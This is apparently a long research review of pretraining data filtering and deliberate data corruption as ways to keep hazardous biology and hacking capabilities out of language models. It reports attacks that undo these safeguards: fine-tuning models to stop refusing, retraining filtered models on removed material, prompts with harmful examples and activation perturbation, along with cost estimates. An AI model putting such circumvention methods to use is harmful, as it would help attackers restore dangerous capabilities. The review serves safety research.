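Most frontier companies do some basic filtering for safety, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026). These companies rarely publish enough to show whether it works. O'Brien and colleagues surveyed developers' disclosures and found no precise account of what any developer had removed, how much, or how it had judged the result.

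Anthropic has since published an experiment of its own. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained models in pairs, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data with the same number of documents. On WMDP questions, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They express this as a share of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing:

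reduction = 1 − (30.8 − 25)/(33.7 − 25) = 33%

By the same formula, O'Brien and colleagues' filters removed 42% to 50% of the lead on the robust multiple-choice questions and at least 84% on the fill-in questions. Filtering therefore reduced the lead in both experiments, but Chen and colleagues' 33% is a drop of only 2.9 points, with a margin of error of 0.4 on each score. Their unfiltered model was also not much better than guessing, so the result is weak evidence about models that know the subject well. Chen and colleagues left resistance to fine-tuning for later work.

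OpenAI's results were less encouraging. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) studied gpt-oss, an open-weight model for which OpenAI had reused an older filter for weapons-related text and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To measure the effect of the cut, they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model that performs similarly on general tests but whose training data had not been cut in this way. They first trained o4-mini to stop refusing, so that refusals would not distort the comparison.

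On biology, gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini, but it should have done worse if removing the hazardous data had worked. Wallace and colleagues concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins". They added that an attacker may also gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text. This is only partly reassuring, because the model may already have learned most of what it could from such text.

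This contradicts O'Brien and colleagues less directly than it seems to. Halving a dataset is very different from removing it, since a fact that appeared a thousand times may still appear about five hundred times. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with invented biographies, showing each fact a tenth as often halved the amount that the models stored, so showing it half as often should reduce that amount much less. The comparison also tests only the halving. Wallace and colleagues report no version of gpt-oss trained without the older filter, so that filter's effect is unknown.

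OpenAI tested what a well-funded attacker could turn gpt-oss into. It assumed a computing budget of several million dollars or so, collected specialised biology data, and used reinforcement learning to train the model to answer harmful requests and use a web browser better. The model's scores on many biology tests rose substantially, partly because it no longer refused. It still scored below o3, a stronger OpenAI model, on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and it was worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols. Nobody put an unfiltered gpt-oss through the same training, so it is impossible to tell how much of that shortfall was due to filtering.

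A more recent case allows a comparison with and without filtering, though for hacking rather than biology. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion weights. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that the company had removed cyber-related data from the model's training but kept its general coding skills. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing weights that would advance the frontier of cyber capability, a more modest goal than making the model incompetent at hacking.

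Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the company's test, in which the model had to turn recently disclosed software vulnerabilities into working attacks in a controlled setting. A version trained with the cyber data succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the filtered version succeeded on 81.0%. The failure rate doubled, but the filtered model could still do most of the tasks and was much better at them than its predecessor, Kimi K3. Maier considers the effect measurable but limited, which seems right.

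Moonshot may have filtered too late, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning of training. Maier reports that Moonshot removed the data from reinforcement learning and mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and the final tuning. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it presumably kept whatever K3 learned about security in pretraining.

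How well removal works also depends on the subject. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same understanding as writing or repairing one, and Moonshot deliberately kept the coding data. A model with strong general coding skills may be able to work out much of what the removed documents would have taught it. It would have more trouble working out which mutations appeared in a particular experiment on a virus.

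The same worry applies to biology as models improve. O'Brien and colleagues' models were small, had no training in following instructions, and answered short questions. The researchers stopped training the unfiltered model when it reached 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test, so even that model knew little. A much stronger model might fill some gaps by reasoning from ordinary biology, so a test of isolated facts would overstate how much filtering had limited it.

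### Errors in the filter

Any filter makes mistakes, and a classifier that does well in testing can fail on real data. Chen and colleagues tried six methods of spotting hazardous documents. One searched for the names of dangerous things. Another compared how well an ordinary model and a model specialised in weapons-related text could predict each document. If only the specialised model predicts a document easily, the document is probably about weapons.

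The researchers had no labelled documents to test these methods on, so they had language models write some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions about what to flag, performed best. It scored 0.96, where 1 means catching every hazardous document with no false alarms. A much smaller model that they fine-tuned for the task scored 0.94.

Running Claude on the whole training set would have cost too much, so Chen and colleagues had the small model flag documents and Claude check the flagged ones. Filtering with the small model alone worked, but the model trained on data filtered by both did slightly better on the hazardous questions than the one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones on which Claude had done well, and that written instructions may not capture what makes a text hazardous.

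A developer can miss less hazardous data by filtering more aggressively, as O'Brien and colleagues chose to do, but this makes the model less useful to legitimate users. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter mainly harmed performance in ordinary chemistry and biology. At the setting they chose, they saw no significant loss in those subjects or in general knowledge, code or prose, though the results for mathematics were noisy.

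O'Brien and colleagues' evidence on this point leaves out the subjects where the damage is likely to be greatest. Their MMLU scores for biology and for other subjects both exclude virology and medical genetics, because these overlap with WMDP. That makes sense for measuring unrelated knowledge, but a nurse or a medical student needs virology. A filter that deletes nearly a tenth of all documents because of two keywords has surely removed a good deal of ordinary medicine.

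More precise filtering may help. Rathi and Radford remove individual tokens instead of whole documents, partly because hazardous terms often appear in otherwise harmless text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists cost and reduced quality of the remaining data among the difficulties of filtering at scale.

The same mistakes would do more harm if developers corrupted flagged pages instead of removing them. If a filter wrongly removes a page about childhood vaccines, the model can learn the same facts from other pages, but if the developer replaces that page with a false one, the model learns something untrue about vaccines. Missing a hazardous document also does more harm, because it gives the model a true account that contradicts the false ones. Corrupting data safely would therefore require a more accurate classifier than filtering would.

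### Knowledge and tendencies

Filtering has done worse against toxic language and willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier projects, one by Maini and colleagues, in which researchers removed toxic or otherwise harmful text before training and then taught the models to behave safely. These models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained on the harmful text. Both groups suggested that a model may need to understand bad behaviour to avoid it.

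O'Brien and colleagues ran further attacks on Maini and colleagues' models. Filtering did not consistently make the models harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour, and a prompt containing examples of the behaviour could elicit it.

O'Brien and colleagues reconcile this with their own success in biology by distinguishing precise knowledge from habits of response, which they call propensities. A few examples may be enough to show a model how to be rude, but not to teach it a whole field of laboratory technique. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds filtering more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

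The distinction is plausible, but O'Brien and colleagues present it as speculation. The experiments behind it used different models, filters and attacks, and the researchers were also trying to remove different things. A better test would filter both kinds of material from the same training set and count how many examples an attacker needs to restore each.

Many of the abilities that worry developers require both facts that a filter can remove and general reasoning that it leaves in place. Troubleshooting a failed experiment is one example. Hacking is another, and Moonshot's results suggest how much of such a skill can survive when the facts are only partly removed.

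## What happened when corrupted biology papers were added to training?

Filtering leaves a gap in a model's knowledge, which an attacker can slowly fill by fine-tuning the model on enough real papers. O'Brien and colleagues hoped that teaching the model false information would slow this down. Intuitively, if a model has already learned the wrong figure for how long a culture takes to grow, fine-tuning has to undo that error as well as teach the right figure. Their experiment is the closest thing to a direct, large-scale test of Rodriguez's proposal.

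### Two sets of false papers

O'Brien and colleagues started with the 24,453 biology papers that come with WMDP, which they also used to attack their models. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the collection twice.

For the subtle version, they instructed Claude to leave school-level biology alone and change only material at college level or above. They told it to replace key numbers, technical terms and the names of organisms, genes, proteins and chemicals with plausible but wrong ones, and occasionally to invent a word. The sample rewrite they supplied slightly misnames a well-known bacterium and describes it as cone-shaped and growing in square colonies.

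For the crude version, Claude had to keep each paragraph's subject but replace the facts about it with vocabulary from school lessons on cell parts. In this sample, the bacterium keeps its real name but is described as a virus with mitochondria. O'Brien and colleagues wanted the result to be "somewhat nonsensical".

The treatment of names may matter a good deal. A model that reads false facts about an organism with an invented name learns nothing false about the real organism, so some of the subtle rewriting may have left the model without information about the real organism instead of teaching it errors as intended. The crude version attached its errors to the right subjects, but they were so odd that they would rarely match the answer choices on a test.

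O'Brien and colleagues took models trained only on strongly filtered text and mixed the false papers into the annealing phase, the last 50 billion tokens of training. Their account of the experiment gives no proportions. The real papers total about 150 million tokens, so if the false ones were equally long and appeared once, they made up about 0.3% of that phase. But because the filter had removed most other text on the subject, the false papers may well have been most of the models' training text about it.

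The timing of the corruption is somewhat uncertain. O'Brien and colleagues list it as "post-training" in the public collection of their models, which would put it after annealing. Either way, it came late, after the models had learned ordinary biology from the text that the filter let through.

### The results, test by test

O'Brien and colleagues compared the two corrupted models with models whose training data had only been filtered. The one favourable result was that the corrupted models seemed slightly slower to learn, as measured by multiple-choice questions, during the main attack of up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the real papers.

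On fill-in questions, the false papers gave no such advantage against the same attack. They also didn't help on plain questions or when the prompt contained sixteen solved examples, and they didn't help against an automatically optimised prompt or disturbances to the model's activations. Outside the fine-tuning attack, they were more likely to raise a model's score on hazardous biology than to lower it. O'Brien and colleagues found no compelling evidence that adding false papers to filtering worked better than filtering alone.

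The slower learning doesn't deserve much weight. The attack used the original versions of the papers that Claude had rewritten, so it directly corrected each falsehood. If false beliefs resist correction, the resistance should have been easiest to see here, but it was slight. The delay may also depend on the attacker's settings. O'Brien and colleagues noticed that starting with small updates and gradually enlarging them made these attacks steadier and slightly more successful. An attacker who kept adjusting the settings might remove the delay.

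The lack of improvement on plain fill-in questions is limited evidence against corruption, because the strongly filtered model already scored 24.4% before any false papers were added, and guessing scores 25%. The false papers could have pushed the score lower only by teaching the model one of the three wrong answers the question writers chose. On the robust multiple-choice questions, the filtered model scored 35.4%, about ten points above guessing, and the false papers did not suppress that remaining capability.

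### How can false biology raise a biology score?

The increases surprised O'Brien and colleagues, since a model should not be able to learn anything true from a text in which everything is false. They suspect that familiarity with biological language from the false papers helped the models exploit shortcuts in the test. The strong filter had deleted every document containing two or more of 6,178 technical terms, so the filtered models had rarely seen this vocabulary before the false papers reintroduced much of it. Similarly, someone who has read only cookbooks with wrong recipes still learns that flour, yeast and ovens go together, and could rule out an answer about diesel on a baking test.

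This explanation is plausible, and it fits the earlier finding that disturbing the filtered models' activations raised their multiple-choice scores but not their fill-in scores. It works less well for fill-in questions, where the model never sees the options side by side. Familiarity might still help there by making the model assign a higher probability to a technical answer than to a plainly worded one, but both this and the original explanation are guesses. The explanation also casts doubt on the experiment's only encouraging result, the slower learning, which showed up only on multiple-choice questions. If shortcuts distort those scores, the slower learning may be a distortion too, because a model that had already picked up the vocabulary would have less to gain from the first few thousand steps of an attack.

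A simpler possibility is that the false papers still contained true statements. The subtle version kept school-level biology by design, and corrupting the rest depended on Claude recognising and changing each advanced statement. O'Brien and colleagues say that false text can't teach true facts "if done correctly", but they describe no check on how much true material survived. Zhu and Kang's experience with supposedly wrong mathematics answers shows that such a check is worth making. A biologist could do it by marking a few hundred sentences as true or false.

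Chance may also have played a part. The download page for *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the unfiltered model from EleutherAI, which led the project, gives scores for several related models before and after annealing. During an annealing phase with no false papers, the strongly filtered model's score rose from 33.3% to 35.4% on the robust multiple-choice questions and fell from 25.7% to 24.4% on the fill-in questions. So scores can shift by a point or two without false papers. The researchers repeated their attacks several times, which shows how much the attacks vary, but the collection contains only one model for each kind of corruption. A second training run might have moved the scores by a similar amount in either direction.

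### Errors that don't agree

O'Brien and colleagues also blame how they produced the documents. Claude rewrote each paper separately, without a shared description of the false biology, so the models probably never learned a coherent set of false claims.

This is the best supported of the explanations. Slocum and colleagues implanted a single false claim using 40,000 documents that all agreed, whereas here 24,453 documents had to falsify a whole field and contradicted one another. If one paper says a cell line grows at 31 degrees, another says 42 and a third says 39, training on all three doesn't favor any one value. With the true papers removed, nothing in the data corrects the errors, but no single error dominates either. The model ends up roughly as uncertain as it was after filtering alone. This explanation also fits Lee and colleagues' finding that student models trained on scrambled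 answers performed about as poorly as models that had never seen the material.

Incoherence explains why corruption added nothing, but not why scores went up. The papers' vocabulary, the true statements left in them, or chance are better candidates for that. O'Brien and colleagues therefore tested the weaker kind of corruption, and they say future attempts may need carefully designed documents. Their result is good evidence against rewriting papers piecemeal, but much weaker evidence against using a false biology that is internally consistent.

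### Training on incompetent answers

O'Brien and colleagues tried a different kind of falsehood on two small models by Maini and colleagues, each with 1.7 billion weights. One had trained on unfiltered data and the other on data without toxic and harmful text. This time, they wanted to change how the models respond to harmful requests in general. They had Claude rewrite the harmful answers to a set of such requests so that the answers still complied and looked believable but would certainly fail. Then they fine-tuned both models on the requests and rewritten answers.

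GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, graded the answers to 250 new requests on whether they were refusals and how correct and specific they were. Higher scores mean more successful harmful answers.

| Attack | Unfiltered model | Unfiltered, trained on incompetent answers | Filtered model | Filtered, trained on incompetent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Prompt with examples | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
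| Optimised prompt | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Disturbed activations | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Fine-tuning a small added set | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The training helped in one case, lowering the unfiltered model's score from 0.67 to 0.29 when the prompt contained examples of harmful answers. The filtered model hardly improved under the same attack. Without any attack, both models scored worse than before, presumably because practice at complying had made them less likely to refuse.

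How bad that is depends on the grading. If a detailed answer earns credit for being specific even when it is wrong, a score of 0.27 could describe a model that complies readily but gives useless answers, which is what the researchers wanted. The fine-tuning results are harder to interpret favorably. After an attack that used 3,900 real harmful examples and ran for 1,218 steps, the models trained on incompetent answers scored the same as the originals or slightly higher, so the attack had removed whatever incompetence they had learned.

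Most other defences also failed against fine-tuning on these models. Circuit breaking reduced the unfiltered model's score to zero without an attack, but fine-tuning brought it back above 0.5. The filtered model with circuit breaking had the lowest scores after fine-tuning, 0.38 and 0.41. O'Brien and colleagues warn against assuming that results from such small models apply to large ones. The experiment is also weak evidence about corrupted pretraining, because the incompetent answers came at the very end of training, where one would expect a shallow effect.

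### What the biology experiment could not show

O'Brien and colleagues used the strong filter for both corrupted biology models, which was reasonable because they wanted to know whether adding falsehoods would improve on filtering alone. But they never tested corruption as a replacement for filtering, and the results of that may be different. A filtered model has seen few true papers on the hazardous topics, so false ones can only make it wrong about things it didn't already know. In an unfiltered model, false papers have to outweigh many true ones, which is harder, but there is also far more knowledge to destroy. A developer whose filter misses a third of the hazardous text is somewhere in between, and might get more benefit from false papers than O'Brien and colleagues did. Krestnikov's results suggest that this would depend on whether the false papers were consistent with each other and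 outnumbered the true ones.

O'Brien and colleagues also report no test of whether the corrupted models stick to their errors when shown a correct document, which is the test that matters most to Rodriguez. They could have run it with their questions about abstracts, and because both models are public, anyone with a similar set of questions still can.

The result may also depend on scale. All the biology models had 6.9 billion weights and were weak in biology by current standards. Even the unfiltered one scored only 36% on the fill-in questions. A model that can barely learn true biology may also be unable to learn a false version well enough for it to interfere with anything. Stronger models might learn a consistent falsehood more thoroughly, but they might also be better at detecting that it conflicts with the rest of biology. The experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger.

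### Work since then

O'Brien and colleagues moved the corruption experiment from the main text to an appendix in the version of the paper that appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, but their conclusions stayed the same. The corrupted models are free to download, but EleutherAI leaves them out of its table of scores, so outsiders who want exact figures have to run the tests themselves.

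Newer research bears on the experiment's premise that a developer can do better than leaving a model ignorant. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text out of pretraining and alternated ordinary training with gradient ascent, which makes the unwanted text less probable. They then fine-tuned a billion-parameter model on medical papers. To match an unfiltered model at predicting new medical papers, it needed over 20 times as many tokens as a model trained with filtering alone.

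So active suppression can add a lot to filtering, at least by this measure, and the failure of the false papers can't be explained by a general rule that developers can do no better than leave a model ignorant. Gradient ascent consistently lowers the probability of the true next word, whatever replaces it. A false paper raises the probability of one particular wrong word, and the next may raise a different one, so scattered errors don't push the model in a consistent direction.

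The comparison is loose because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicts text, much of which is style and phrasing, whereas O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about facts. Gradient ascent also doesn't teach the model anything false, so the result doesn't directly support using disinformation. But a developer who already has a method that multiplies the attacker's work by 20 would want false papers to do at least as well.

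In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) trained models to put critical errors in their hazardous answers once an attacker removes their refusals. The paper's scope excludes attackers who already have correct information to fine-tune on.

### A fairer experiment

A better test would train several groups of models on equal amounts of text and vary only the text about a harmless field, such as beekeeping. Because the field is harmless, the researchers could publish every false document, ask experts to check the documents for remaining true information, and write test questions that include the false answer among the options. The scores could then help them tell whether a model has learned the falsehood or is guessing.

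| Group | What it reads about the target field |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | The true documents |
| Filtered | Nothing |
| Neighbouring field | Nothing, but extra true documents on a related subject with similar vocabulary |
| Scattered errors | Documents falsified one at a time |
| Coherent errors | The same number of documents, all written from one description of a false world |
| Mixture | The true documents and the coherent false ones together |

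The group trained on the neighbouring field would show whether learning the vocabulary is enough to raise the score. If true documents about wasps raise the beekeeping score as much as false documents about bees do, the models are improving because they learn the language, not because of the falsehoods. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that their false papers failed to implant coherent beliefs, and comparing scattered with coherent errors would test this. Training on the mixture of true and false documents would show whether falsehoods can help a developer who has no working filter.

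The main measurement should be how much true text an attacker needs:

resistance gain = T(corrupted) / T(filtered)

Here T is the number of tokens of true documents needed to raise a model to the unfiltered group's score. A gain of 1 means that the falsehoods made no difference, and a gain below 1 means that they helped the attacker. Glarou and Jaggi's figure of over 20 is a similar ratio, but it is based on text prediction instead of a test score. A fair comparison would require tuning the attack separately for each model, since a setting that suits the filtered models may work poorly on the corrupted ones. The researchers should also correct some of the falsehoods and test the model on the others. If teaching a model the truth about queens also makes it less likely to repeat the falsehoods about drones, then coherence is a weakness, because an attacker needs only a small part of the true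 literature.

Each group needs several training runs, because a difference of a point or two between single runs could be chance. Training every model from scratch would take a lot of computing, since O'Brien and colleagues put one complete run at about 15,600 hours of processor time on high-end chips. But annealing uses only an eleventh of the tokens, so it takes roughly 1,400 hours, and they have released both the filtered and the unfiltered models from just before that stage. A university group could use those to repeat the original biology experiment with coherent documents and the missing controls. Testing falsehoods that are present from the start of training would still require full runs, probably with smaller models.

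## How much degradation survives fine-tuning and larger models?

Experiments on small models are useful to a developer only if the results hold for large ones. A larger model learns more from each document, so an attacker might need fewer accurate papers to restore the missing knowledge, and the model may be better at inferring what it never read. But a larger model trained on everything knows far more about a specialised field, so it can lose more when that field is removed from the training data. Several groups have measured the net effect by training series of models of increasing size, nearly always with filtered rather than corrupted data.

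### How far a filtered model falls behind

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless substitute for a hazardous field, and biology as the neighbouring field whose knowledge the models should keep. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on educational web pages, scaling the amount of text with model size. One series of models trained on all the pages, and another skipped every document that a classifier had labelled medical. Two more series filtered individual tokens. In the milder version, medical tokens stayed in the input, but the models were not trained to predict them. The stricter version, called removal, also replaced those tokens with a placeholder.

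They measure the damage as a compute slowdown:

slowdown = C(filtered) / C(unfiltered)

The slowdown is the computation used to train the filtered model divided by the computation an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on medical papers. For the largest models, it was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token removal. A 1.8-billion-weight model that never saw the medical words therefore predicted medical papers about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computation.

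The numbers are so large partly because loss falls slowly as computation grows. If every tenfold increase in computation cut the loss by 10%, a 30-fold slowdown would mean a loss about 17% higher, and a 7,000-fold slowdown a loss about 50% higher. The larger figure is also less certain because it seems to depend on extending the unfiltered curve below the smallest model. By the usual rules for matching text to model size, the largest model in the series took only roughly 900 times as much computation as the smallest.

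Other tests confirm the damage. On two medical exams, the largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing. When asked how adults get botulism, one of them listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Leaving material out of the training data can therefore produce fluent wrong answers without adding any false medicine. Such answers are much of what Rodriguez wants from disinformation, though few people would believe this one.

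The slowdown also grew with model size. Rathi and Radford found that loss on medical text followed a power law in both series, with a smaller exponent for the filtered models:

unfiltered loss = a × C^(−α)

filtered loss = b × C^(−β), with β smaller than α

Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of computation gives

slowdown = (b/a)^(1/α) × C(filtered)^(1 − β/α)

The last exponent is positive, so the slowdown keeps growing for as long as the two power laws hold.

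Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, saw the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights after removing text on cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. They suggest that when a small model improves on nuclear physics papers, it is mostly learning how English and scientific prose work, which it can learn equally well from other text. In their account, a large model has already learned that, so more of its improvement has to come from the physics.

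### When the filter mislabels text

Rathi and Radford's token classifier agreed with their reference labels 89% of the time. To see how much mistakes matter, they flipped a random share r of its labels, which gives an error rate of

error = 1 − 0.89 × (1 − r) − 0.11 × r

Flipping 5% of the labels, for example, raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%. Even a small increase like this made filtering much less effective when the labels were fairly good, but further errors mattered less when the labels were already bad.

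A developer can compensate for a poor classifier by deleting anything remotely suspicious. This removes nearly all the medical text along with much harmless text, but a large enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from what remains. In tests with models of up to 521 million parameters, aggressive filtering moved the results in that direction, though the models also did worse at everything for their size.

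Roland and colleagues tested a more serious failure by withholding the labels from half of the training data, which the filter then treated as harmless and let through. They report a compute ratio, roughly the inverse of the slowdown, so 1 means filtering had no effect. The filtered models scored 0.85 on the fields the researchers were trying to remove.

Their own method did better, with a ratio of 0.60. It adds a small module to each layer of the network for every restricted field. A labelled cybersecurity document always updates the cybersecurity modules, but updates the shared weights only half the time. The developer can later delete those modules, which removes most of the model's knowledge of cybersecurity. Unlabelled documents update everything, but Roland and colleagues suspect that once a module has specialised, similar unlabelled documents mostly change that module too. False documents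 would also seem most useful when a filter misses some documents, but the modules don't require anyone to write falsehoods.

Timing also mattered. When Rathi and Radford let a model read medical text for the first 40% of training before they began filtering, the slowdown was about a tenth as large. This fits the modest effect that Moonshot got from removing hacking data late in training. It also suggests that false text may work less well if a developer adds it at the end, after the model has learned the true version.

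### Training against the removed text

A developer who has found the hazardous documents can do more with them than throw them away. Glarou and Jaggi used theirs as examples of what not to predict. A classifier ranked all the documents by medical content, and the most medical ones, making up 20% of the tokens, left the training data. The model then trained normally on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, it took one step of gradient ascent on documents from the most medical 5%:

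ordinary step: weights ← weights − η × gradient of the loss on permitted text

suppression step: weights ← weights + c × η × gradient of the loss on medical text

Here η is the usual step size, and c makes the suppression steps bigger. c was 5 for most models and 3 for the largest. The plus sign means that these steps make the medical text less predictable.

Gradient ascent tends to wreck a finished model, but here the ordinary training steps between ascent steps kept repairing the general damage. Training algorithms track running averages of recent gradients, and Glarou and Jaggi kept separate averages for ascent and ordinary steps. When the steps shared their averages, the model looked much worse at medicine at the end of training, but nearly all of the extra damage disappeared within the first few steps of an attack, so the initial loss of performance was a poor guide to how long it would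 last. Sharing the averages also made performance on biology papers collapse.

For the attack, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted new papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how many tokens this took, in millions. The RMU column is for models trained on filtered data and then treated with RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations.

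| Model size | Document filtering | Token removal | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with gradient ascent | Gain from gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 14 times |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20 times |

The gain over filtering rose from three times to twenty, and no other method came close. But the amounts of text are tiny. The largest model trained on about 20 tokens per weight, or 20.6 billion tokens, so the attacker's share was

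2.09 million / 20.6 billion ≈ 0.01%

The papers O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack average about 6,200 tokens, so 2.09 million tokens is about 340 papers, and the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone is about 16.

A model can't learn medicine from 16 papers, so the measure must also be capturing something else. The unfiltered model had learned its medicine from educational web pages, while the attacked model was trained on research papers like those in the test, so it could catch up partly by learning how such papers are written. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem in their work on unlearning by giving the original model the same extra training before comparing the two. Glarou and Jaggi did not give their unfiltered model this training, so their figures probably understate what it takes to restore medical knowledge.

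They also measured the probability the models assigned to the correct answers to medical exam questions. For the two largest model sizes, they continued the attack until it had used 0.08% as many tokens as pretraining. At the end, the suppressed models were still worse at medicine than the filtered models, but no worse than the models trained with token removal. Gradient ascent may therefore have delayed recovery compared with token removal, the best filtering method, without leaving a lasting difference.

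The trend with size is also less favourable than it looks in the last column. From the smallest model to the largest, the tokens needed to undo gradient ascent grew about fivefold, but the pretraining text grew ninefold, so the attack's share of pretraining tokens fell from about 0.017% to 0.010%. The gain looks so large because the number of tokens needed to undo ordinary filtering didn't grow at all.

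In a side experiment on their smallest models, Glarou and Jaggi compared gradient ascent with six other ways of suppressing medicine. Some of these specified what the model should predict instead, for example by training it to spread its probability evenly or to copy a small model trained only on the filtered data. None offered as good a trade-off between resistance and general performance. Glarou and Jaggi suspect that specifying a replacement adds assumptions that don't help. False documents also specify a replacement, so this result is evidence against using them, but it is weak evidence because none of the replacements was a false fact.

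### Larger losses and cheap repairs

Maiwald and colleagues trained all their protein models, which ranged from 8 million to 3 billion weights, on 315 billion tokens each. In one test, the models predicted how mutations would affect a protein. The score is the rank correlation between their predictions and laboratory measurements, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two orderings match perfectly.

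Between the smallest and largest sizes, the unfiltered model gained 0.196 on viral proteins, while the filtered model gained only 0.071. On other proteins, they gained 0.232 and 0.231. Filtering thus removed nearly two-thirds of the improvement from increased size on viral proteins, and almost none on other proteins. The effect varied considerably across viral families. Retroviruses, the family on which the unfiltered models performed best, accounted for more than three-quarters of the largest filtered model's extra loss when predicting viral sequences. Some other families showed almost no effect on the mutation test.

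Larger models also took more compute to repair. Restoring the ability to predict viral sequences took less than 0.04 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations) for models of up to 35 million weights, 4.1 to 4.6 for 650 million, and 14 to 24 for 3 billion. At $4 an hour for a high-end chip, the repair at 3 billion weights would cost $47 to $79. The mutation scores recovered sooner, for about $16 to $23 at the same rate. The repaired models were slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but this loss was far smaller than the gain on viral ones.

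Filtering can become more effective with scale and still take little training to undo compared with the original run. Its effectiveness is the gap between a filtered model and the same model trained on the full data, which widens with scale because the unfiltered model improves so quickly. Undoing it takes little training because filtering deliberately leaves general abilities intact, so an attacker has to add only the missing speciality and can train solely on text about it.

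The compute slowdown is a misleading guide to how much fine-tuning an attacker needs. A slowdown of 7,000 doesn't mean the attacker needs thousands of times as much compute as before, or anything close to the compute used in pretraining. In Rathi and Radford's attack on their largest models, token removal withstood about 13 times as much fine-tuning as RMU, and document filtering about 1.5 times as much. Token removal therefore took roughly nine times as much fine-tuning to undo as document filtering, although its slowdown was more than 200 times as large.

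The studies disagree about whether larger models are harder to repair. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more tokens to recover, though they had expected the opposite. The larger models learned more from each step, but they had much more to recover. Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed a smaller share of their pretraining computation to recover. Part of the disagreement arises because Rathi and Radford, unlike Maiwald and colleagues, gave their larger models more pretraining text, so the same amount of retraining was a smaller share of the total. This difference can't explain why Glarou and Jaggi's larger filtered models needed no more tokens than the smaller ones. That result might instead reflect the models learning the style of medical papers.

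Roland and colleagues also found that larger filtered models resisted fine-tuning better, but their attacker had the same half a million tokens per field at every model size. That was about a fifth of the text on each field that the unfiltered model was trained on at the smallest size, and about one five-hundredth at the largest. Much of the apparent resistance may come from not increasing the attacker's data as the models grew, and Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with more data to recover more capability.

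### Attacks on a released model

Evo 2's developers relied on data exclusion as a safeguard, leaving viruses that infect animals and plants out of the DNA model's training data. To test this safeguard, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight version on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans and tested it on 12 others. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that gives each of DNA's four letters equal probability scores 4.

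On the 12 unseen genomes, the median perplexity fell from 3.83 to 3.55 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on viruses that infect bacteria instead lowered it to 3.73, and the difference between the two fine-tuned models wasn't statistically significant. On the 110 training genomes, perplexity fell to 2.16, so much of what the model learned was probably specific to those genomes. The fine-tuned model was slightly better than chance at identifying which mutations help an unfamiliar virus escape antibodies, with an AUC of 0.59, compared with 0.8 for a specialised tool. As Maiwald and colleagues point out, there is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so nobody knows how much of the lost ability fine-tuning restored.

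Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, varied how closely the attacker's data matched the target. When they fine-tuned Evo 2 on the other species in a virus's genus, perplexity on the missing species fell to the level of ordinary training data within 50 steps. That took 0.72 chip-hours, or about $3 at Maiwald and colleagues' price. In two cases where a whole genus was missing and they trained on the rest of its family, 1,000 steps lowered perplexity by only about 20% in one, and 2,000 steps made no significant difference in the other.

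A longer attack of 28.9 chip-hours raised Evo 2's rank correlation on viral mutations from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of a protein model trained without such a filter. But that correlation is still low, and Wei, Siegel and Henderson, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, call the recovered ability far too weak for reliable misuse.

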